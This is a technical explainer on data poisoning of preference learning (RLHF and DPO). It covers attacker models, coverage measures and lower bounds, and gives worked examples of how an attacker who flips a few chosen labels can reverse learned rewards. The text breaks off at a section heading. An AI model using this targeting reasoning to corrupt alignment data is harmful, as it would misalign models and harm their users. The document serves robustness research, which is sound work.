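# Does diverse comparison data protect preference learning against poisoning?

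## Preference learning and what a poisoner can change

Preference learning is a family of machine-learning methods that fit a reward function, or a policy directly, to judgments of which of two outputs is better. A policy assigns a probability to each action available in a situation. A language model is a policy whose situations are prompts and whose actions are responses. Developers use comparisons when nobody can write a formula for good behavior but people can still say which of two attempts they prefer. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which learns a reward function from comparisons and then searches for a policy that scores well on it. Engineers have used RLHF in robots, games, recommender systems and ChatGPT.

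The judgments often come from crowds of people whom the developer does not know, and some may have reasons to mislead. Data poisoning is tampering with training data to change what a system learns. Someone who controls a small share of the comparisons could try to teach a model that rude, false or dangerous answers are good. Their success may depend on how varied the comparisons are as well as on the size of that share.

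### From comparisons to a policy

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) describes the usual pipeline, using InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, as its example. The developer starts with a language model that has had supervised training. Existing models write several responses to each collected prompt, and a human labeler ranks them. The developer then fits a reward model by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make the observed rankings most probable. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that the reward model scores its responses higher. InstructGPT's method breaks each ranking of K responses into K(K−1)/2 pairs, so one dishonest ranking of four responses can put six wrong labels into the data.

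This pipeline is "offline" when the developer collects all the comparisons before training starts, and "online" when new ones arrive as the policy changes. Most of the theory on poisoned preferences concerns the offline case, where the developer can use only the dataset already collected.

Direct methods merge the last two steps. The most common is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, go through the derivation. Suppose the final step of RLHF maximizes reward minus β times a penalty for drifting away from the supervised model π_sft. The best policy π* then has a closed form: π*(a|s), the probability of response a to prompt s, is proportional to π_sft(a|s) · exp(r(s,a)/β). Solving for the reward gives

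r(s,a) = β ln[π*(a|s) / π_sft(a|s)] + β ln Z(s),

where Z(s) is a normalizing constant that depends on the prompt alone. Two responses to the same prompt share the same Z(s), so it cancels when one subtracts their rewards. The developer can therefore put the policy's own log-ratios where the reward difference would have gone, and fit the policy straight to the labels. No separate reward model is necessary.

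### Why only the difference matters

Both routes need an assumption about how labels arise. Nearly all of this literature uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a labeler prefers response a₁ to response a₀ is

P(a₁ beats a₀ | s) = σ(r(s,a₁) − r(s,a₀)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is called the sigmoid. When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of winning. A reward difference of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. Honest labels are therefore noisy. When the true difference is 1, about 27 in 100 favor the worse response, so nobody can tell that a label is poisoned from that label alone.

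The theory usually adds that the reward is linear: r(s,a) = ⟨θ, φ(s,a)⟩. Here φ is a known feature map that turns a prompt and response into a list of d numbers, θ is an unknown list of d weights, and the brackets mean "multiply entry by entry and add up". For a language model, Zhu and colleagues note, φ is typically the network with its last layer removed. Putting the linear reward into the Bradley–Terry formula gives

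P(a₁ beats a₀ | s) = σ(⟨θ, x⟩), with x = φ(s,a₁) − φ(s,a₀).

The vector x is the difference feature, and the problem is now ordinary logistic regression on x. Whatever the two responses have in common cancels out, so if both responses in every pair have the same length, we can't learn how much people care about length from any number of pairs. Zhou and colleagues show that DPO leads to the same regression if the policy class is log-linear (the log-probability of a response is linear in φ, up to a normalizing term).

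The difference feature also determines how a false label can affect training. Let y = 1 if a₁ won and y = 0 if it lost. The log-likelihood of one comparison is ln(1 − σ(⟨θ,x⟩)) + y⟨θ,x⟩, and y appears only in the last term. Flipping the label therefore changes the gradient, the direction in which training pushes θ, by exactly x or −x, whatever the current value of θ. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) prove the corresponding result for log-linear DPO, where the shift is β times the difference feature. An attacker who can only flip labels can thus push θ only along difference features already in the dataset. Each new direction that varied data adds helps the fit but also gives the attacker another direction in which to push θ.

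### Measuring the damage

An error in θ matters only if it leads to worse behavior. If the learned weights are somewhat off but the same response still comes out on top for every prompt, the mistake has cost nothing. The standard measure of damage is for this reason the suboptimality gap,

SubOpt(π̂, π†) = V(π†) − V(π̂),

where V(π) is the average true reward that policy π earns, π̂ is the policy that comes out of training, and π† is a target policy chosen for comparison. If π̂ picks a response worth 0.4 less than the target's on half of all prompts, and matches it on the rest, the gap is 0.2. The target is often the best possible policy, but it need not be.

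In tasks that take several steps, such as a robot making a sequence of moves, the labeler compares two whole sequences, called trajectories. The horizon H is the number of steps in a trajectory, and V adds up the reward over all H steps. Answering a single prompt is the case H = 1, with the entire response counting as one action. Both H and the feature dimension d appear as multipliers in the guarantees, usually raised to some power.

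### Three attackers and ten comparisons

A guarantee against poisoning means little without knowing what the attacker can do. Let ε be the poisoned fraction, the share of comparisons the attacker can target (written α in some papers). Three types of attacker recur in work on preference learning.

Strong contamination, in which an attacker can corrupt both labels and features, is the standard worst case in robust statistics, the study of estimation from partly corrupted data. As Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) define it in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, the adversary inspects n honest samples, removes up to εn of them and puts arbitrary points in their place. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) applies this model to preferences. The attacker reads the whole dataset and may then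 rewrite up to an ε share of the comparisons, changing the label, either trajectory, or all three. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same attacker for systems with several agents. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues call their model "Huber contamination", but Diakonikolas and Kane use that name for a weaker model, in which the adversary acts without seeing the honest samples and can add points but not remove any.

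*Strong contamination of labels only.* Zhou and colleagues' attacker also inspects everything first. It may then assign any label to at most an ε share of the comparisons, but it cannot change the prompts or responses.

*Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (Weng, He and Zhou, 2026) assumes that labels are corrupted at a uniform rate. Each observed label is drawn independently from the mixture (1−ε)G + εB, where G is the honest distribution for that label and B is an arbitrary bad one. Every label has the same probability ε of being corrupted, and the attacker cannot choose which ones are.

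An example with ten comparisons shows how much these powers differ. Suppose responses have two features, accuracy and courtesy. In pairs 1 to 8 the responses differ only in accuracy, and honest labelers chose the more accurate one in seven of the eight. In pairs 9 and 10 they differ only in courtesy, and the more courteous one won both times. Let ε = 0.2, which is unrealistically high but gives a whole number of comparisons, two out of ten.

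An attacker who controls both labels and features can replace pairs 9 and 10 with two more accuracy pairs. The dataset then holds no information about courtesy, and no estimator can recover it. Alternatively, the attacker can replace the two pairs with invented courtesy pairs, in which the responses are as far apart as the features allow and the rude one is labeled the winner.

The labels-only attacker can flip both courtesy pairs, though not remove them, so that the ruder response is preferred in each. Flipping two accuracy pairs instead does much less harm. The more accurate response is then preferred in five of eight pairs rather than seven, and the fitted weight falls from ln 7 ≈ 1.95 to ln(5/3) ≈ 0.51. The weight shrinks by almost three quarters but stays positive, so the more accurate response still scores higher.

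Under uniform-rate corruption, the chance that the bad source labels both courtesy pairs is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The bad source supplies two of the ten labels on average, but there is an 11% chance that it supplies none and a 32% chance that it supplies three or more. These fluctuations become small relative to the total in a dataset of realistic size. This attacker differs from others because it cannot choose which pairs to corrupt, so an error rate proved against uniform-rate corruption may not hold against someone who can.

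All three models keep the size of the dataset fixed. Yang and colleagues distinguish label flipping from data injection, in which the attacker appends new pairs. Strong contamination of labels and features is at least as powerful as injection when both corrupt the same share of the final dataset, because the attacker can replace honest comparisons instead of adding new ones.

### How to read an error rate in ε

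Theorems in this area bound the suboptimality gap by a multiple of some power of ε. Three powers are common, and Mandal and colleagues obtain all three under different assumptions about the data, though they obtain the fastest only approximately.

| Rate | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 | Cut in ε that halves the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 2 times |
| √ε | 0.32 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 4 times |
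| ε^(1/4) | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 16 times |

With 1% of the comparisons poisoned, the three rates give 0.01, 0.1 and 0.32. The last column is relevant to deciding whether to pay for better vetting of labelers. Catching half of the poisoners halves the bound on the damage at the rate ε, but lowers it by only 16% at the rate ε^(1/4).

These figures omit the multiplier in front, which can be large. If rewards for a single response lie between 0 and 1, no gap can exceed 1, so a bound of 50√ε is uninformative until ε falls below 0.0004. Lower-order terms in the exponent can matter too. Mandal and colleagues state their fastest rate as ε^(1−o(1)), which behaves like ε in the limit, but they explain that the actual dependence is ε · exp(√(ln(1/ε))). At ε = 0.01, the extra factor is about 8.5 and the product is 0.085, hardly better than √ε, which is 0.1. The advantage over √ε becomes clear only at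 much smaller ε.

A rate of this sort is also an upper bound on the harm that the worst attacker can do to one particular algorithm. A bound of √ε does not show that any attacker can cause that much harm. Showing that would require a matching lower bound, an argument that no algorithm can do better.

Even honest data leave some error. With clean comparisons, Zhu and colleagues show that under suitable conditions the gap shrinks like √(d/n), where n is the number of comparisons, so a hundred times as much data cuts it tenfold. With poisoned data, Mandal and colleagues note that most of their bounds take the form g(ε) + c/√n. Only the second term vanishes as the dataset grows. If d = 100, ε = 0.01, the poisoning term is √ε and all multipliers are one, then both terms are 0.1 at 10,000 comparisons. At a million, the sampling term has dropped to 0.01 and the poisoning term is still 0.1. This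 assumes that the attacker's share, ε, stays constant, which means 100 bad comparisons in the smaller dataset and 10,000 in the larger. If the attacker could corrupt only 100 labels, the poisoning term would also shrink as honest data were added.

Some floor of this kind is unavoidable with any algorithm. Suppose a developer asks about a single pair repeatedly, under uniform-rate corruption with ε = 0.01, and the labels split exactly evenly. The honest preference for the first response could be anything from 49.5% to 50.5%, depending on which response the corrupted labels favor. In Bradley–Terry terms, the true reward difference is between −0.02 and +0.02, and ten million more labels would not determine its sign. Diakonikolas and Kane make the general argument for mean estimation: if an attacker can make two different truths produce the same data, no method can tell them apart.

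More data of the same kind will not lower this floor, but data of a different kind might. In the ten-comparison example, two flipped labels reversed the result for courtesy because only two pairs tested it. With the same dataset size and poisoned fraction, the developer could have collected five accuracy pairs and five courtesy pairs. If the more courteous response had won all five courtesy pairs, the same two flips would have left courtesy ahead three to two. Suppose the attacker's powers, the fraction ε and the target policy π† are fixed, and n is large enough to make sampling error negligible. How does the largest gap V(π†) − V(π̂) that the attacker can force depend on which comparisons the developer collects?

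## What it means for comparisons to cover a feature space

To answer that question, one needs a number for how heavily a dataset tests each possible difference between responses. Theorists get it from a matrix of the difference features. For a dataset of n comparisons with difference features x₁, …, xₙ, Zhu and colleagues define

Σ_diff = (1/n)(x₁x₁ᵀ + … + xₙxₙᵀ).

Mandal and colleagues use the expected value of the same quantity, E[(φ(τ₀) − φ(τ₁))(φ(τ₀) − φ(τ₁))ᵀ], where policy μ₀ generates the first trajectory in each pair, τ₀, and policy μ₁ generates the second, τ₁. Researchers call this matrix the difference covariance, although a true covariance would subtract the mean first.

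For any vector w of length 1, wᵀΣ_diff w is the average of ⟨w,x⟩² over the comparisons, called the second moment in direction w. It is large if many pairs differ along w or if a few differ greatly, and it is zero only if no pair differs along w. In the ten-comparison example, suppose the eight accuracy pairs differ by one unit of accuracy and the two courtesy pairs by one unit of courtesy. The second moment is then 0.8 for accuracy, 0.2 for courtesy, and in between for any mixture of the two. The smallest second moment over all directions is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_diff, which is 0.2 here. With five pairs of each kind, it would be 0.5.

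Uniform coverage means that this smallest eigenvalue is at least some positive number ξ times a scale factor. Mandal and colleagues write the condition as Σ_diff ≽ ξL·I, where L is a bound on the length of any trajectory's feature vector and I is the identity matrix. The notation A ≽ B means that wᵀAw is at least wᵀBw for every w. Nika and colleagues scale by the horizon H instead of L, so a ξ of 0.01 can mean different levels of coverage in the two papers.

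*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) relates the smallest eigenvalue to the attacker's budget. It studies data with numerical rewards instead of comparisons, and it scales features to length 1 or less, which keeps ξ at or below 1/d. Its guarantee is informative only if ε is no larger than ξ. With a bigger budget, the attacker can corrupt all the data along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, and the estimated reward in that direction can then be arbitrarily wrong. The ten-comparison example is at this limit, since ε and the smallest eigenvalue are both 0.2 and the attacker can corrupt every courtesy pair.

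### What leaves coverage unchanged

Σ_diff does not depend on the preference labels, because swapping the two responses turns x into −x and leaves xxᵀ unchanged. An attacker who only flips labels therefore cannot change a dataset's coverage, but one who can also rewrite responses can. For this reason, the coverage conditions in the theory apply to the data before the attack. The algorithm that Mandal and colleagues propose for uniform coverage begins with a robust estimate of Σ_diff, because the matrix computed from the poisoned data may be wrong.

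ξ does not depend on dataset size or the number of annotators. If a developer collects a second label for every pair, n doubles but Σ_diff stays the same. Recruiting more annotators may make it harder for one attacker to control a given share of the labels, but that would lower ε and leave ξ unchanged.

Varied wording adds coverage only to the extent that the feature map φ captures the variation. Ten thousand prompts on different subjects cover a single direction if the two responses to each differ only in accuracy, so a few dozen prompts whose responses differ in many ways could cover more. Coverage therefore depends on both the dataset and the feature map, and a developer who adds a feature to φ may find that the old data do not cover it.

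### Covering outputs but not differences

A dataset can contain every kind of response and still leave the rewards for some features untested. For example, one prompt might have four responses with feature vectors (1,1), (1,0), (0,1) and (0,0), where the first feature is whether the response cites a source and the second is whether it is courteous. If half of the comparisons pair (1,1) with (1,0) and the other half pair (0,1) with (0,0), then half of the responses cite a source, but within each pair either both do or neither does. Every difference feature is (0,1), so the second moment for citation is zero and, as with responses of equal length, the labels provide no information about its reward.

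To describe the outputs themselves, Mandal and colleagues use a second matrix, the average covariance:

Σ_avg = E[(φ(τ₀) + φ(τ₁))(φ(τ₀) + φ(τ₁))ᵀ].

Despite its name, Σ_avg uses the sum of the two feature vectors, not their average. In the citation example, the sums are (2,1) and (0,1), and the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_avg is about 0.38. The outputs therefore cover the feature space by this measure, but their differences do not, because the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_diff is 0.

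Pairing the same four responses differently can give the opposite result. If the developer compares (1,1) with (0,0) and (1,0) with (0,1), the difference features are (1,1) and (1,−1), and Σ_diff is the identity matrix. The comparisons now test both rewards equally. But both sums are (1,1), so the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_avg falls to zero. The two matrices always add up to twice the second-moment matrix of the first outputs plus twice that of the second outputs, so re-pairing a fixed set of responses only changes how this total divides between Σ_diff and Σ_avg. The second pairing also shows that Σ_avg can miss a direction in which the outputs vary, so it is a stricter test than output coverage requires.

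Nika and colleagues explain why preference learning over several steps needs both kinds of coverage. A learner must work out how actions change the situation, which requires data on the situations and actions themselves, whatever the labeler compared them with. They measure this coverage with the ordinary covariance E[φφᵀ] at each step. That is enough in standard reinforcement learning, where the data include the rewards. Because preference data lack rewards, the difference covariance has to be well behaved too. The difference covariance matters most for a system that gives a single response to each prompt, since it doesn't have to learn how actions change the situation.

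### Two groups of responses

A slightly larger example shows how much the effect of an attack can depend on coverage. Six responses to a prompt form two groups of three, and responses in the same group have equal rewards. The developer has 1,000 comparisons, and the attacker can flip the labels on ten of them, or 1%.

In the first dataset, only 20 comparisons are between the two groups, and the better group wins 15 of them. If the fit gives each group a single score, the estimated reward gap is the log-odds, ln(15/5), or +1.10. The attacker flips ten of the 15 wins, which changes the count to 5 to 15 and the estimated gap to −1.10, so a policy trained on this reward would choose from the wrong group every time. In the second dataset, 400 comparisons are between the groups, and they split 300 to 100. The estimated gap before any flips is again +1.10. Ten flips change the split to 290 to 110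 and reduce the gap only to +0.97. The attacker would have to flip 100 labels, a tenth of the dataset, to produce even a tie.

We can find the second moments by giving each response its own feature, so that its vector has a 1 in that position and zeros elsewhere. The direction that separates the groups has entries of +1/√6 for one group and −1/√6 for the other. A comparison within a group has no component along this direction, while a comparison between the groups has a component of 2/√6, whose square is 2/3. The second moment is therefore two thirds of the share of comparisons that are between groups, which is 0.013 in the first dataset and 0.27 in the second.

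The damage falls as the second moment rises because each flip changes the winning share by one over the number of crossing comparisons. Near a share of p, the log-odds change 1/(p(1−p)) times as fast as the share, which is 5.3 times at p = 0.75. For the second dataset, this gives a drop in log-odds of (10/400) × 5.3, or 0.13, which matches the exact result. For the first dataset, the estimate is 2.7 and the actual drop is 2.2, because the approximation holds only for small changes. Raising the second moment 20-fold cut the damage about 17-fold.

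### The comparison graph

Zhu and colleagues point out that when every response has its own feature, the difference covariance Σ_diff is the Laplacian of a graph, divided by n. The graph has a point for each response and a line for each comparison. Its Laplacian is a matrix in which each diagonal entry is the number of comparisons involving that response, and each off-diagonal entry is minus the number of comparisons between the two responses.

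One eigenvalue of a Laplacian is always zero, because adding the same constant to all six rewards changes no comparison. Zhu and colleagues rule out this direction by requiring the weights to sum to zero. The smallest remaining eigenvalue is the Laplacian's second-smallest, which graph theorists call the algebraic connectivity. It is positive exactly when the graph is connected, meaning that a chain of comparisons links any two responses. If the comparisons in the two-group example are spread evenly over the pairs of each type, the group direction has this eigenvalue, which is 0.013 in the first dataset and 0.27 in the second. The other four directions have eigenvalues of about 0.50 each in the first dataset and 0.43 in the second. The five eigenvalues always add up to 2, since each difference feature has squared length 2, so stronger coverage of one direction means weaker coverage elsewhere.

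Zhu and colleagues also suggest that the next comparison should be the pair whose difference the data cover worst, as measured by xᵀΣ_diff⁻¹x with a small stabilizing term. Without that term, and considering only the directions that comparisons can reveal, a pair from different groups scores 53 in the first dataset and a pair from the same group scores 4. In the second dataset the scores are 5.6 and 4.6, so the choice of the next pair matters little.

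Statisticians have linked this spectrum to the accuracy of rankings. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) proved tight upper and lower bounds on the best possible error, which depend on the comparison graph through the eigenvalues of its Laplacian. In *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs*, Yang and Ma (2026) proved that on any sufficiently connected graph the error in every score is of order 1/√λ, up to logarithmic factors and a factor for the spread of the scores. Here λ is the algebraic connectivity of the Laplacian before dividing by n. Adding comparisons never reduces λ, so extra honest data never make their bound worse.

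Extra comparisons can do harm when an attacker controls a fixed share of the data. Suppose the developer with 20 crossing comparisons collects another 1,000, all inside the groups. The unnormalized λ stays at about 13, but the second moment in the group direction halves to 0.0067. An attacker who controls 1% of the data can now set 20 labels, enough to decide every crossing comparison. The attacker could make the better group lose all 20, which would send the maximum-likelihood estimate of the gap to minus infinity.

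### Published results on corrupted rankings

Several works study rankings with dishonest participants, but their settings mostly don't cover the two-group example. *Adversarial Top-K Ranking* (2016) assumes a mixture of faithful and adversarial annotators, with all votes on a given pair drawn independently from one distribution. *Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (2022) allows a much stronger attack, in which the dishonest voters know the honest votes, the true scores, the comparison graph and the learning algorithm.

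Both works assume an Erdős–Rényi graph, in which every pair has the same chance of being compared. Once such a graph is dense enough, it rarely has parts joined by only a few comparisons. Yang and Ma note that its connectivity is then at least of the order of the average number of comparisons per item, which is about as high as any design could achieve with the same amount of data. In both works, the attacker therefore faces good coverage from the start.

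In other work, the attacker can change the graph instead of the labels. In *Top-K ranking with a monotone adversary* (2024), the adversary looks at an Erdős–Rényi graph and adds any pairs it likes, but the comparisons on those pairs follow the true scores. The added pairs can still mislead an estimator designed for evenly spread data. Yang and Ma let the adversary see the initial outcomes before it chooses the extra pairs. Their error bound still holds, and it depends on the connectivity of the enlarged graph, but it does not protect against flipped labels.

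*CURATRON* (2024) does allow comparison results between language-model responses to be corrupted, and the number of corrupted pairs can grow with the square of the number of responses. It treats missing comparisons as corrupted too. Its method recovers the ranking by assuming that the matrix of preference probabilities has low rank after a suitable transformation, so the intact entries can be used to infer the others. This assumption about how preferences are structured replaces one about which pairs the developer compared. None of these results shows how the damage from chosen label flips depends on the connectivity of an arbitrary graph, which is the relationship the two-group example suggests.

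### Covering only what a target policy uses

Uniform coverage is hard to achieve in a dataset with thousands of features. Many directions may be irrelevant to any policy worth learning, so partial coverage conditions require data only in the directions that a target policy π† uses. Four such measures recur in the literature, and all four can be computed in one small example.

Suppose responses to a single prompt have three features, accuracy, courtesy and formality, with formality scored +1 for formal, −1 for casual and 0 for neutral. Source μ₀ gives an accurate response, (1,0,0), 80% of the time and a courteous one, (0,1,0), 20% of the time. Source μ₁ always gives a plain response, (0,0,0). Because the plain response contributes nothing, Σ_diff and Σ_avg are both diagonal with entries 0.8, 0.2 and 0. Uniform coverage fails because every response is neutral in formality. The target policy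 gives the accurate response half the time and the courteous one the other half.

*Relative condition number.* This measure compares the target's second moment with that of the data in every direction and takes the worst ratio:

C_rel = sup over w of (wᵀΣ_target w) / (wᵀΣ_data w).

Zhang and colleagues count 0/0 as 0, so a direction that neither the target nor the data uses is ignored. For preferences, Mandal and colleagues use difference covariances in both the numerator and the denominator, and the target's responses can be paired with those of μ₁. In the example, the ratios are 0.5/0.8 for accuracy and 0.5/0.2 for courtesy, so C_rel is 2.5, the larger of the two. If the target gave a formal response to even one prompt in a thousand, C_rel would be infinite. For the planning stage, Mandal and colleagues also use a version with the target's own covariance in the numerator and Σ_avg in the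 denominator.

*Generalized coverage ratio.* Gabbianelli, Okolo and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for Linear MDPs*, look only at the target's average feature vector m = E[φ] under π†. With Λ for the data's covariance matrix, the version that Mandal and colleagues adopt is

ν = mᵀΛ⁻²m, with Λ = Σ_avg.

The average is used because, with a linear reward, the target policy's value is ⟨θ, m⟩, which depends on the policy only through m. In the example m is (0.5, 0.5, 0), so ν is (0.5/0.8)² + (0.5/0.2)², or 6.6. Λ has no inverse here because its entry for formality is zero. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) solves this by using a pseudo-inverse, which inverts only the nonzero part of the matrix, and requiring m to lie in the space the data span. Without that requirement, an uncovered direction would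 add nothing to ν and so would appear harmless.

The *largest density ratio* is the maximum of π†(a|s)/μ(a|s) over all responses, where μ is the source of the data. It measures how much more often the target produces a response than the data source does, and it does not depend on features. With μ₀ as the source, the two ratios in the example are 0.625 and 2.5, so the largest is 2.5.

*Average density ratio.* Weng and colleagues average the same ratio over the target's own responses:

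C_avg = E under π† of [π†(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)],

where the reference policy π_ref generates both responses in each pair. With μ₀ in that role, the example gives 0.5 × 0.625 + 0.5 × 2.5, or 1.56. This quantity is one plus the chi-squared divergence between the two policies, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Gabbianelli and colleagues attach that identity to ν with one feature per action, but the algebra gives it for C_avg.

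Weng and colleagues call C_avg a single-policy concentrability coefficient, to distinguish it from all-policy versions, which require the data to cover every policy in the class. Another coefficient has almost the same name. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define theirs through reward differences, relative to a baseline policy π′. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) writes out the formula. For each candidate reward r, let e be the error that r makes about the reward difference between two responses. The coefficient is the largest value, over all candidates and never below zero, of

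E[e] under π† and π′ / √(E[e²] under the data).

The coefficient is large if some wrong reward function fits the data well but misjudges how much better the target is than the baseline. For linear rewards without further restrictions, it equals √(mᵀΣ_diff⁻¹m), where m is now the average feature difference between target and baseline. It is 1.25 in the running example, with the plain response as the baseline. Zhan and colleagues also proved lower bounds showing that offline preference learning needs a condition of this kind.

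The baseline is essential because comparisons can cover the choice between two responses well without covering the value of either one alone. Zhu and colleagues give the example of two responses with features (1,1) and (1,0). Comparing them tests only the second feature, so the data do not cover (1,1) by itself, and the coefficient grows without limit if there is no baseline. Subtracting (1,0) as the baseline leaves only the tested feature, and the coefficient is then at most 1.

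Two related conditions apply in other settings. For settings with several agents, Nika and colleagues use unilateral coverage, which requires data on a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy) and on every policy that results when one agent deviates from it. For online learning, Weng and colleagues use coverability, the smallest density-ratio bound that any single data source could achieve for all policies in the class at once. Coverability depends on the task and the policy class, not on the dataset.

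### Which conditions imply which

Small changes to the running example pull the four measures apart.

| Case | Largest density ratio | Average density ratio | C_rel | ν |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2.5 | 1.56 | 2.5 | 6.6 |
| Target gives its accurate answer in a wording absent from the data, with the same features | ∞ | ∞ | 2.5 | 6.6 |
| Courteous response has a courtesy feature of 0.1 instead of 1 | 2.5 | 1.56 | 2.5 | 625 |
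| Target is formal 5% of the time, casual 5%, accurate 45%, courteous 45% | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | 5.4 |
| Target is courteous 1% of the time, the data source 0.01%; both are otherwise accurate | 100 | 1.98 | 100 | about 10,000 |

Uniform coverage bounds both feature-based measures if it holds for the matrix used to define them. If no relevant feature vector is longer than B and the matrix's smallest eigenvalue is λ_min, then C_rel is at most B²/λ_min and ν is at most B²/λ_min². Uniform coverage does not bound the density ratios, because a response that never appears in the data can still have features that the data cover thoroughly. This matters for language models, where the same long response seldom occurs twice.

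A bound on the largest density ratio gives the same bound on C_avg, since an average cannot exceed a maximum. It also bounds C_rel. If the target produces no response more than C times as often as μ₀ does, and μ₁ independently supplies the other response in both cases, then no average of squares can be more than C times as large under the target as under μ₀. The second row shows that the converse fails, and *Bi-Level Offline Policy Optimization with Limited Exploration* (2023) describes the relative condition number as "considerably weaker" than density-ratio assumptions. Zhang and colleagues note that C_rel and the largest density ratio are equal with one feature per response and ordinary output covariances.

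Either C_avg or C_rel can be the larger. The second row has an infinite C_avg and a C_rel of 2.5, while the last row has a C_avg of about 2 and a C_rel of 100. C_avg stays small in the last row because the target seldom gives the response that the data rarely include, so the large ratio gets little weight in the average. The square of the coefficient from Zhan and colleagues never exceeds C_rel when both use the same baseline and linear rewards, because the square of an average is at most the average of the squares.

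If C_rel is finite, the data cover every direction the target uses, so ν on the same matrix is also finite, but C_rel does not determine how large ν is. Shrinking the courtesy feature tenfold multiplies the courtesy part of ν by 100 but does not change C_rel, because the rescaling cancels in a ratio of second moments. The theorems limit such rescaling by bounding the lengths of both the features and the weights. C_rel can also be infinite when ν is finite. In the fourth row, C_rel is infinite and ν is 5.4, because the target's formal and casual responses cancel in the average, so formality adds nothing to the target's value, however much it is worth.

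Mandal and colleagues likewise conclude that the two conditions are not directly comparable, and they credit the point to Gabbianelli and colleagues. Gabbianelli and colleagues, however, compare ν with the target's average of φᵀΛ⁻¹φ, a closely related quantity that always lies between C_rel and d times C_rel. Mandal and colleagues also measure ν and C_rel on different matrices, Σ_avg for ν and Σ_diff for C_rel. As the citation example showed, good coverage on one of these matrices does not guarantee any coverage on the other. Because ν does not measure whether the comparisons have tested the reward, Mandal and colleagues' result for bounded ν still assumes a finite C_rel for the differences.

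## How much protection the best possible coverage can give

Even if the developer could choose every comparison freely, an attacker with a fixed share of the data could still do harm. Zhang and colleagues proved a lower limit on that harm for linear Markov decision processes, which are multi-step problems where the rewards and the chances of moving between situations are both linear in d known features. No algorithm can guarantee a suboptimality gap below order dHε in these problems, where H is the horizon and ε is the poisoned fraction. The limit holds even if the learner picks the data distribution in advance and the attacker changes only rewards.

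### Why the limit grows with the number of features

A one-step version with ten actions shows how the proof works. Each action has its own feature, so d = 10. The developer collects 10,000 numerical rewards, and the attacker can change 100 of them (1%).

The actions' shares of the data add up to one, so at least one action supplies no more than a tenth of it. Call this action B and suppose it has 1,000 rewards. Consider two possible cases that the developer cannot tell apart beforehand. In the first, action A earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.05, and all other actions earn nothing. The second is the same except that B earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.10. About 100 of B's rewards are then positive, and the attacker uses the entire budget to set them to zero. This leaves the developer with the data that the first case would have produced.

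Since the data are the same in both worlds, the learner must respond the same way in both. Choosing A loses 0.05 if B also gives a reward, and choosing B loses 0.05 if only A does. Choosing between them by coin toss loses 0.025 on average in either world, and no rule can guarantee a smaller average loss. In general, the two rewards are dε/2 and dε, and this lower bound is dε/4. The attack works only if neither the number of B's samples nor the number of its positive rewards exceeds its expected value, which Zhang and colleagues show happens with probability at least one quarter.

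The attacker can identify B from the sampling distribution alone, without reading the dataset. Sampling B more often doesn't protect the developer, because some other action then becomes the rarest. For longer problems, Zhang and colleagues place the crucial choice at the end of a tree of situations. The learner reaches that choice within about half the horizon H and then collects the same reward at every remaining step, so the loss grows in proportion to H.

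Zhang and colleagues contrast this result with robust mean estimation, where the best achievable error does not grow with the dimension. They attribute the difference to a multi-task effect. The learner in the example must estimate ten separate averages from one dataset, and an attacker who targets only one of them raises the contamination in that average's data from ε to dε.

### From rewards to labels

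Most of this argument also applies to comparisons. Some response is still the rarest, the attacker can target it, and two worlds can produce the same data. Weng and colleagues argue that learning from preferences is at least as hard as learning from rewards because a comparison contains less information. But the number of labels the attack requires has to be worked out separately, because a Bradley–Terry label has different noise from a numerical reward and the attacker cannot set the label to zero.

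Suppose one prompt has d possible responses, each with its own feature. Each comparison involves two responses, so the responses' shares of the comparisons add up to two, and some response B appears in at most 2/d of them. In one world, another response A has reward Δ/2 and the rest, including B, have reward 0. The second world is the same except that B has reward Δ. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so B's chance of winning any comparison differs between the worlds by at most Δ/4. The attacker can hide B's advantage by turning some of its wins into losses, which on average requires changing at most (2/d) × (Δ/4), or Δ/(2d), of all labels. An attacker with a budget of ε can therefore hide a reward of Δ = 2dε. By the same reasoning as before, the learner cannot guarantee a gap below Δ/4, or dε/2.

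With ten responses and ε = 0.01, the attacker can hide a reward of 0.2, and the limit on the gap is 0.05. The attacker in this argument only flips labels. Strong contamination also lets the attacker rewrite responses, so it cannot make the limit lower. This argument doesn't produce the factor H, because one label already applies to a whole trajectory.

The factor d depends on the attacker being able to choose which comparisons to corrupt. Under uniform-rate label corruption, only a share ε of B's labels come from the bad source, however rare B is. These labels can shift B's chance of winning by about ε, which hides a reward of about 4ε. This construction then gives a limit of about ε, with no factor of d.

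### Spreading the data makes every direction thinner

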